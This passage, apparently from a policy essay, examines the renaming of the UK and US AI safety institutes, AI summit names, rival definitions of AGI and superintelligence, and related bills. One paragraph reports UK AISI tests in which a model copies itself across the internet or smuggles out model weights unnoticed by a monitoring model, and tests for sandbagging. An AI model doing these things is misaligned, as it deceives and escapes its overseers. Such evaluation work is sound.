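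He could have cited an older policy in his defence. In the UK government's introduction to the 2023 summit, which had "safety" in its title, ministers had written that bias, discrimination and misinformation were "best addressed by the existing international processes" and by each country's own processes. Yet when the government launched the institute shortly after the summit, it promised to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely. The 2025 decision returned the institute to the summit's narrower list of risks.

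The free-speech exclusion is odder, since ministers were ruling out work that the institute's 2023 testing priorities had never included. They may have had an American audience in mind, because Republicans in Washington often associated AI safety with censorship.

Research on loss of control, on the other hand, grew. The autonomous systems team built 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out the weights of an AI model (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. The team also planned tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation so that its testers underestimate it. This work concerns the behaviour of models themselves rather than criminals or foreign spies.

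A separate team at the AI Security Institute works on alignment. Its members describe their subject in *UK AISI's Alignment Team* as systems that are outside human control and following a course that could cause "egregious harm". They think no known technical remedy is reliable for AI more capable than people at most tasks. The institute and its partners then offered more than £15 million for outside research on the problem, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, with some room for larger ones (Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025)). The fund was open to fields far from policing, such as computational complexity and cognitive science.

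The AI Security Institute kept working on these subjects after the attention had passed. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* has chapters on loss of control and on societal impacts, and tracks how well successive models do at simplified versions of self-replication and AI research. Its website still lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. The institute has £66 million a year, an interim director from the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Bengio on its advisory board.

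Birtwistle's worry about jobs also turned out partly misplaced. The agenda describes societal resilience as a new activity for 2025 and includes threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market. It also covers dependence on AI in critical infrastructure and the instability that interactions among many AI agents could cause. The institute therefore now studies, under the name "security", some social harms that it had not listed for testing under its "safety" remit.

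A list of subjects doesn't show how many people work on each, and the institute withholds part of its programme as sensitive. Funding and published tests are harder to fake, and both support the same conclusion about loss of control. Kyle's claim holds for most of the institute's work, but not for bias.

### The American institute loses "safety"

The US AI Safety Institute was in a weaker position. The Biden administration had created it in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Axios (2025) reported in February that the new administration was targeting it in mass firings of probationary employees. Most of the institute's staff were probationary because it was so new. According to Fortune (2025), deep cuts would be hard to reconcile with the views of the incoming commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who had praised NIST's AI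 work at his confirmation hearing.

In early March 2025, before the institute was renamed, NIST sent a revised research agreement to the companies, universities and other organisations in the institute's consortium. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, relays a report by the magazine Wired that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and told them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". Biometric Update describes a stronger instruction, to remove all references to the three terms from the partners' objectives. A researcher can continue a project after a skill is dropped from the list, but probably not after having to delete the project's objective.

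On 3 June Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) contains his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This was a strange thing to object to, because most of the duties he then gave the centre concerned national security. It was to:

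- arrange voluntary testing agreements with developers and look for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons";
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and check the adversaries' systems for backdoors and other "covert, malicious behavior";
- help industry to develop voluntary standards;
- represent the US abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

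The announcement does not include loss of control among its examples of risks. The words "such as" leave room for it, and after the incidents of 2026 an official could hardly call it undemonstrated. But the centre's duty to look for covert behaviour covers only adversaries' systems, although an American model that concealed its actions from its own developer would pose a very similar technical problem.

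Observers immediately disagreed about how much had changed. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition.

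The centre continued testing. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes this work as national security testing. According to MeriTalk, the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. That October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark made in partnership with the centre to help agencies judge the risks of using AI in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

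The extra "S" in that headline comes from another renaming. President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", so the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the US centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April, the administration had hired and fired a director within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. Two former officials said that the White House had asked the staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that this would let politicians soften the findings, while others hoped it would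 bring the centre more prominence and money.

Outsiders therefore know little about what the centre tests now. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

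The consortium also dropped "safety" from its name in late May 2026. NIST said the change reflected "newly expanded goals", including innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). Yet FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six new task groups, including one on the "bias and limitations" of generative tools and another on risks and impacts. The American consortium therefore has a group on bias, a subject the British institute has given up. It isn't clear whether the group will study discrimination or the "ideological bias" that worries the administration, and the consortium had not made public any record of its earlier meetings or results.

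### "Safety", "Action", "Impact"

The summits dropped "safety" from their names before the institutes did, and the change drew less comment. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 was followed by the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main text | What it says about severe risks |
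|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not |
| AI Seoul Summit, 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries, including the US, and the EU, but not China | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight |
| AI Action Summit, 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India, but not the US or Britain | Nothing specific; it commends the two earlier summits' work on safety |
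| AI Impact Summit, 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China | Nothing specific; it calls for secure and trustworthy AI |

The Seoul summit dropped "safety" from its name but did not pay less attention to severe risks. Ministers described those risks in more detail than they had at Bletchley, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing them. Attention to severe risks declined later, at the Paris summit.

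The French government chose the name "Action" in 2024, before Trump won the presidential election, so his administration can't have caused that change. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* quotes the Paris declaration, which commits its signatories to AI that is "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", as well as "safe" and "secure and trustworthy". Safety is one of the declaration's many aims, which also include wider access to the technology.

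Vice President JD Vance spoke at the Paris summit and called for less regulation. He said that an earlier conference had been titled AI safety, but that he had come to talk about opportunity. The future of AI, he said, would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". No one from the US AI Safety Institute had been invited. But in the same speech Vance also addressed security, promising to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and warning other governments about working with authoritarian regimes.

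The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance thought governments were regulating too much. The British government said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't deal with the "harder questions" about national security. If that explanation was sincere, Britain wanted the declaration to cover serious risks more fully.

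Three days later, Kyle announced the new name in Munich. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents the refusal and the renaming as one sharp turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities. The timing and the gratuitous mention of free speech suggest that ministers were thinking of Washington. But the institute's research since then is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain turned away from safety itself.

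The institutes also belong to an international network, launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share resources and test models jointly. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that includes neither "safety" nor "security". By then two of the most prominent members had dropped "safety" from their own names, and governments that disagree about which risks are serious can still agree to measure AI systems.

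### Did the new names protect the work?

People who care about severe risks interpret the renaming hopefully, as a way for officials to continue the research under a name nobody would attack after "safety" had become a partisan word in Washington. The British record is consistent with this, since work on misaligned models gained money and staff while ministers talked about crime and national security. But it doesn't show that the institute had been in danger. The Labour government had not proposed to close it, and the new name was more likely to help relations with the Americans than to save the institute.

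The American institute was in danger of being abolished, but it still exists. The new name may have helped by letting Lutnick claim to have reformed the institute when he might otherwise have had to abolish it. AI companies also wanted the institute, and in 2026 OpenAI was asking for it to have more money and support. But it has not been well protected, since it has no permanent head, a small budget and no recent publications.

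The less hopeful reading, that the new word narrowed the work, is right about bias in Britain. Ministers had already kept bias off the main agenda of a "safety" summit, so the change to "security" didn't force them to drop it, but it did make the exclusion easy to defend. Most people will understand a minister who calls software that copies itself a security threat, but he would struggle to say the same of software that rejects women's job applications. Whether or not talk of catastrophe distracts individuals from present harms, the institute's remit had room for both in 2023, and ministers removed bias from it in 2025.

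The US House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act* (June 2026) would move the American centre further towards a focus on security, as in Britain. It would establish the centre in law, give it $20 million a year and rename it the "Center for AI Security and Innovation". The centre would evaluate risks to national and economic security, above all from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The bill does not list loss of control, but the director could add other work. The director could also choose whether to publish any evaluation, and would need a company's consent to publish information it had supplied.

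## "Artificial general intelligence"

None of the institutes that governments renamed in 2025 has "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in its name, although several companies whose models they test say they are trying to build it. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, perhaps with its new model, GPT-6 Astra. He ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

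His remark did not trigger any law or cost anyone money. Six months earlier, a formal declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence could have ended its payments to Microsoft under their contract.

The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 paper on military technology by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Researchers used the term for a distant ambition and had little need to say exactly what would count as success.

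### Jobs, percentiles and psychological tests

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI uses AGI to mean highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". But the market value of work depends on more than ability. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, lists wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward as other factors. If a country banned AI from practising medicine, the same software would do less valuable work there without becoming any less able.

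Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead proposed a series of levels in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They rate a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can do. "Emerging AGI" equals or somewhat exceeds an unskilled person. "Competent AGI" reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th. The comparison includes only people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English essays are compared with those of fluent writers. The tasks include learning new skills but exclude physical work.

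Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They thought their "Competent AGI" level came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by the term, and placed the economic threshold in OpenAI's charter two levels higher. A model could therefore be AGI by the usual standard long before it met OpenAI's.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It gives equal weight to ten abilities, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests, and reserves the term AGI for a score of 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, which includes retaining new information such as the ending of a novel that a user showed the model the day before.

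An ordinary average lets a high score in mathematics offset a very low score in memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculated the scores using a range of averages, some of which fall sharply if any single ability is close to zero. GPT-5's total dropped to about 24%, although its test answers were the same.

### Does GPT-6 Astra qualify?

Nobody has shown that Astra meets the charter's definition. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task, but the score doesn't compare Astra with people who do such tasks for a living. If "economically valuable work" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, Astra clearly fails. Because OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, Morris and colleagues suspect that it did not mean to include physical work.

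Astra probably does count as "Competent AGI". It scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize, a foundation that compares AI with people. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales says this benchmark measures fluid intelligence and how efficiently a system adapts, which is close to the ability to learn that DeepMind's ladder requires. Other companies' models scored far lower that month, with xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10%. To qualify, Astra would need to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, not all, so a few odd failures would not disqualify it.

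But no one has run the full comparison. The foundation called Astra "meaningful progress" and said it was not claiming the model was AGI. In March, Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in areas such as attention and social cognition. They proposed testing models on ten faculties and comparing the results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which also uses the median person as its standard, described the models available in June, three months before Astra's release, as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough".

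Under the psychological definition, the answer is probably no. A model that cannot store memories would score only 90%, even with full marks for the other nine abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues do not accept very long prompts or searchable files as substitutes, because the model still learns nothing. The consultancy Forrester describes much the same weakness in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* (2026), noting that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months. Forrester nevertheless decided that Astra met the firm's own definition of AGI.

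| Definition | Standard of comparison | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Most economically valuable work | People doing the work | Not shown; no, if manual work counts |
| "Competent" on most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Probably yes |
| Full marks on ten cognitive abilities | Well-educated adult | Probably not |
| "Generally smarter than humans" | Unspecified | Yes, according to Brockman |

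The last definition is also OpenAI's. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) reports that Brockman left readers to decide for themselves and added, "I think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chipmaker and major OpenAI partner, agreed. Walsh was confident that someone would find something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. They could all be right, since they were applying different standards.

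### The clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to conclude early that AGI had been achieved, while Microsoft had a reason never to accept that conclusion.

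The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too loose for an agreement involving so much money. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems had the *ability* to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

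Hendrycks and colleagues object to defining AGI by profit because an iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. The profit test made no sense as a definition of intelligence, but it was reasonable in a contract because it stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI before its investors could expect their money, and because accountants can count profits. There could still have been a long legal dispute over what counted as an "ability" to earn them.

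In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, but the announcement did not give the panel's criteria. Several things still depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until verification or through 2030, whichever came first.
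- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would remain the exclusive provider of access to OpenAI's models for outside developers until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, so a declaration of AGI could no longer cut it off from the technology. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI by itself. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, which engineers can measure.

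In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they amended the contract again. According to Microsoft (2026), OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. In September, Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

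The term "AGI" had legal force in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the companies spent years bargaining over it. They first replaced its ordinary meaning with a profit figure, then let referees decide whether AGI had been reached, and finally amended the contract so that it no longer relied on the term. A little over four months later, when the claim no longer had consequences under the contract, OpenAI's president said the company had reached AGI. The timing doesn't show that the amendment caused the claim, since Astra was also a much better model, but Microsoft would have had strong reason to contest the claim under the earlier terms.

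### Why regulators write "general-purpose AI"

A legislature that used AGI as a legal trigger would face the same problem but could not renegotiate. Someone would have to rule on whether a model qualified as AGI, and its developer would argue for whichever answer cost it less. The developer could deny to an inspector that the model was AGI even after advertising it to customers as AGI.

The EU's AI Act does not use the term "artificial general intelligence", and its category of "general-purpose AI model" does not require comparing a model with people. Astra falls within that category whether or not Brockman is right, so its developer's duties do not depend on philosophers agreeing about the term.

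The Act's powers still have limits. Constantin points out that the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. In the United States, the government's review of Astra before release was voluntary and expressly did not amount to permission. Neither limit comes from the choice of term. European legislators could have given the Commission earlier access to general-purpose models, and a law about "AGI" could have included the same restriction on when the Commission may evaluate them.

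Bengio's International AI Safety Report also focuses on "general-purpose AI" and treats AGI as a possible future development. This scope allows it to review evidence about existing models and still discuss loss of control. Governments that disagree about whether AGI is coming probably also found the report easier to support as a result. However, "general-purpose AI" and "artificial general intelligence" sound alike, and a minister reading quickly could easily confuse them.

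### Official texts that use "AGI"

American defence law uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must study technologies that could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and propose how the department should adopt and control such systems. Its report to Congress is due at the end of January 2027.

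A vague term does little harm there because the committee places no duties on companies and its members can plan for several versions of AGI without choosing one. The term also gave them a mandate to consider systems more advanced than any the department has, which a definition limited to existing products would not have done.

AGI has been mostly a peripheral topic at the United Nations. In 2025, a council of former General Assembly presidents, which does not speak for the UN, published an expert panel's report on the transition to AGI. The panel called for a special session of the Assembly, a framework convention and a study of a possible new agency. That August, the Assembly created a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on the governance of AI, without limiting either to AGI. Member states had agreed on the outline of both in 2024, so the experts' choice of the term "AGI" can hardly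 have affected either.

Chinese documents pose a different difficulty because the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence"; *tongyong* covers both "general" and "general-purpose". In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng* and to preventing its risks. Depending on the translation, China's leaders had endorsed either building a machine as capable as a person or developing an industry in large models, roughly the class of software that the EU was preparing to regulate.

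Context sometimes shows how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it that dealt largely with computing power, training data, large models and their applications. "General-purpose AI" describes most of these well. But a Beijing research institute with the same phrase in its name openly pursues human-level intelligence, so "AGI" is sometimes the right translation. China's binding rules of 2023 avoided the problem by regulating "generative AI" services, which produce text, images and other content for the public.

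The choice of translation matters most to foreigners. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Readers who translate every *tongyong rengong zhineng* as AGI will find far more evidence that China is racing towards it, and so a stronger case for such a programme, than those who translate the term as "general-purpose AI". The 2026 defence act fell far short of the commission's recommendation, creating a planning committee but no crash programme.

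### Is the term any use to a government?

Critics have plenty of evidence that the term AGI is vague. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects competing definitions, including one that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill, a much higher bar than matching the median adult. Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria keep shifting as AI masters tasks once thought to need human intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds a gap even in their careful definition, which does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

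The term is also promotional. Brockman used it to launch a product, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term". The Decoder reported that Altman and his chief scientist had earlier set a target of building an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" when the time came, which leaves regulators without a standard to apply until then.

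People who want governments to use the term reply that laboratories are spending enormous sums to reach AGI, and that officials who refuse to discuss it will plan only for products already on sale. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. A government that has never considered AGI couldn't judge whether that condition had been met, or decide what to do if two companies claimed to meet it.

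This is a good argument for planning, which makes the Pentagon's committee a sensible response, but it is a weaker argument for writing the term "AGI" into law. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay in favor of stopping both AGI and superintelligence, divides AGI into weak, partial and full versions and describes the first two as grades of general-purpose AI. Officials could likewise prepare for very capable systems using terms already in law.

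Regulators could also plan for particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that might arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, attack critical infrastructure, carry out AI research without people, or replace nearly all human labour. Each would concern a different ministry, and each is easier to test for than general intelligence. OpenAI took much the same approach with Astra. It slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model's hacking abilities could reach the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety framework, and it withheld the most powerful of those abilities from ordinary users. Fried's account of the launch mentions no precaution taken because OpenAI thought the model might be AGI.

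## "Superintelligence"

"Superintelligence" means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, a higher standard than AGI. In 2023, advocates who wanted governments to act on AI risk warned one another that the word sounded too much like science fiction. By September 2026, the word was in the title of a bill before the US Congress, and President Trump wanted to use it for all AI.

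### From Good to Bostrom

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good expected this machine to design better machines, which would then design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". People in AI now call the process recursive self-improvement, or RSI.

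The philosopher Nick Bostrom did most to popularise the term "superintelligence", chiefly through his 2014 book of that title. He defined it as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He counted "collective superintelligence", a large number of lesser minds organised so well that together they far outperform anything that exists now.

Software that equals the median lawyer, accountant and translator might be AGI, but by these definitions it isn't superintelligent until it clearly outperforms the best people in those professions. A chess program that beats every human player is neither AGI nor superintelligence, because it only plays chess. If Good was right about an intelligence explosion, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, so people who fear superintelligence often want to regulate AI well before it reaches AGI.

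### A product and a national goal

In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and promised everyone their own, which would know them well and help them reach their goals. He said other companies wanted to direct it centrally and automate all valuable work. The letter doesn't define superintelligence, and an assistant that knew its user well and gave good advice would fit most of Zuckerberg's description without outperforming the best humans at anything.

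Trump made superintelligence a national goal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he rejected a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said AI was now "officially called super intelligence". *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that he disliked "artificial" because it "makes it sound fake", and quotes his prediction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The leaders who spoke after him kept saying "artificial intelligence". In Washington, however, the new term became part of the name of the Commerce Department's testing centre.

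Trump's usage makes it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence, because the word would then include chatbots and spam filters. Congress can define the term as narrowly as it likes in a statute, but a campaign slogan doesn't come with a definition, so a voter who has heard the president may reasonably think that the campaigners want to ban AI.

### The October 2025 statement

The best-known demand for a ban came from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter. Its one-sentence statement, given in full in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

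According to the blogger Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, superintelligence refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to what Good and Bostrom had in mind, and describes AI well beyond AGI.

More than 1,000 people had signed the open letter on superintelligence when The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* covered its launch. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the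 signatories. None of those four had signed the 2023 letter.

The word "superintelligence" probably helped to recruit signatories. The 2023 letter's demands would have affected products that were only months away, whereas nobody yet had a superintelligence to give up. A person could sign the 2025 statement and go on using, selling or investing in existing AI, and the institute encouraged this by saying in its release that AI tools could help people to flourish. The statement's introductory paragraph also gives many reasons to object, including lost jobs, lost freedom and dignity, national security risks and extinction, so a bishop, a trade unionist and a general could each sign for a different reason.

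Nobody has tested the word "superintelligence" against an alternative, and other things had changed too. By late 2025 large companies were openly announcing that they meant to build superintelligence, which they had seldom done in early 2023, and the public had lived with chatbots for nearly three years. The statement was also very short, which gave people little to disagree with. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it, though they had signed an equally short statement in May 2023 which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The word "prohibition" seems to have discouraged some people from signing the later statement, although "superintelligence" may have attracted other signatories.

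Critics said the sentence could not be turned into policy. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, dismissed it as vague for that reason. The organisers had already responded in the introductory paragraph, where they said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many people opposed a rush. That is a reasonable aim for an open letter, though it leaves the difficult work of drafting policy to others.

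A more awkward objection is that scientists may be unable to agree that superintelligence is safe until someone has built it. Stuart Russell, the textbook author, who signed the text, replied that it was not really a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures before developers go ahead. Regulators ask for evidence of safety before anyone switches on a nuclear reactor, but they know far more about reactors than anyone knows about superintelligence, which doesn't yet exist.

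The second condition is no clearer. The organisers' poll, which Zvi cites, found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo, but the organisers didn't say how much public support would be enough to end the prohibition.

Within five months, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had quoted the statement in a draft bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) for a moratorium on building new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The draft's findings quote the statement next to the 2023 letter and name Hinton and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the statement's supporters. The quotation is used to justify the moratorium, but the bill's operative rule regulates data centre construction.

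### Two bills, two definitions

Congress had first taken up the word a few weeks before the statement. On 29 September 2025, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which would set up an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program" in the Energy Department. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, developers would have to submit advanced systems for testing before release, including tests for loss of control. The department would use the results to advise Congress on possible rules for artificial superintelligence.

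The bill defines superintelligence as a system that meets three conditions. It can work by itself for long periods towards broad goals in open-ended surroundings, it can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and it may be able to change itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control. The bill uses a separate test, a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations, to decide who has to submit a system for testing. The definition of superintelligence affects only what the department plans for. MIRI, which wants to stop superintelligence altogether, found only "a handful of small issues" with the bill in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025).

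Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, gave the word much more to do. Their bill would make it a crime to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. In the summary they published on 3 September 2026, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, offered two alternative tests:

- The system shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed people's across "a broad range of domains or tasks".
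- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

The first test describes AGI. To pass it, a system only has to match people, and only across a broad range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, probably passes. The second test is also loose, because "undermining" a government is much easier than disempowering humanity. Software that produced very persuasive false news might pass it.

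The bill's sponsors seem to have noticed the first problem. In *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, Stan (2026) writes that the text they introduced on 23 September covers a system that outperforms humans in *most* domains or tasks, or one able to destroy or disempower humanity.

| Text | How it must compare with people | Over what range | Legal consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
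| Good, 1965 | Far surpass the cleverest | All intellectual activities | None |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Greatly exceed | Virtually all domains | None |
| Statement, 2025 | Significantly outperform everyone | Essentially all cognitive tasks | None; asks for a conditional prohibition |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Match or exceed | Most domains or tasks, plus autonomy and self-modification | Planning by the Energy Department |
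| Sanders and Casar, summary | Match or exceed | A broad range | Permanent ban |
| Sanders and Casar, as introduced | Exceed | Most domains or tasks | Permanent ban |

Legislation sets a lower standard for superintelligence than philosophy does. Even after the September change, beating people at most tasks is far easier than significantly outperforming everyone at essentially all of them. The definition in the bill that carries prison sentences requires only one of two conditions, while the definition in the bill that only requires a plan has three conditions that must all be met. This reverses the usual practice of attaching the strictest definition to the harshest penalty.

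The ban also covers more than its title suggests. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic." *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the bill's definition of the term as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Roll Call, include deceiving people, modifying one's own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

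Reason argues that the bill would therefore outlaw AI already in use, citing the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". A court would not treat a press release as proof of what a model can do, but Reason's point about the bill's text is sound. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. Lawyers could argue over whether that is "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate", as Reason notes, has no such qualifier.

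### A mathematician that can't count the chairs

A model might prove theorems no human could, and write and reason better than almost anyone, yet be unable to reliably count the chairs in a photograph. It would not be superintelligent under Good's definition, because a child can do something it can't. It probably wouldn't be under Bostrom's either.

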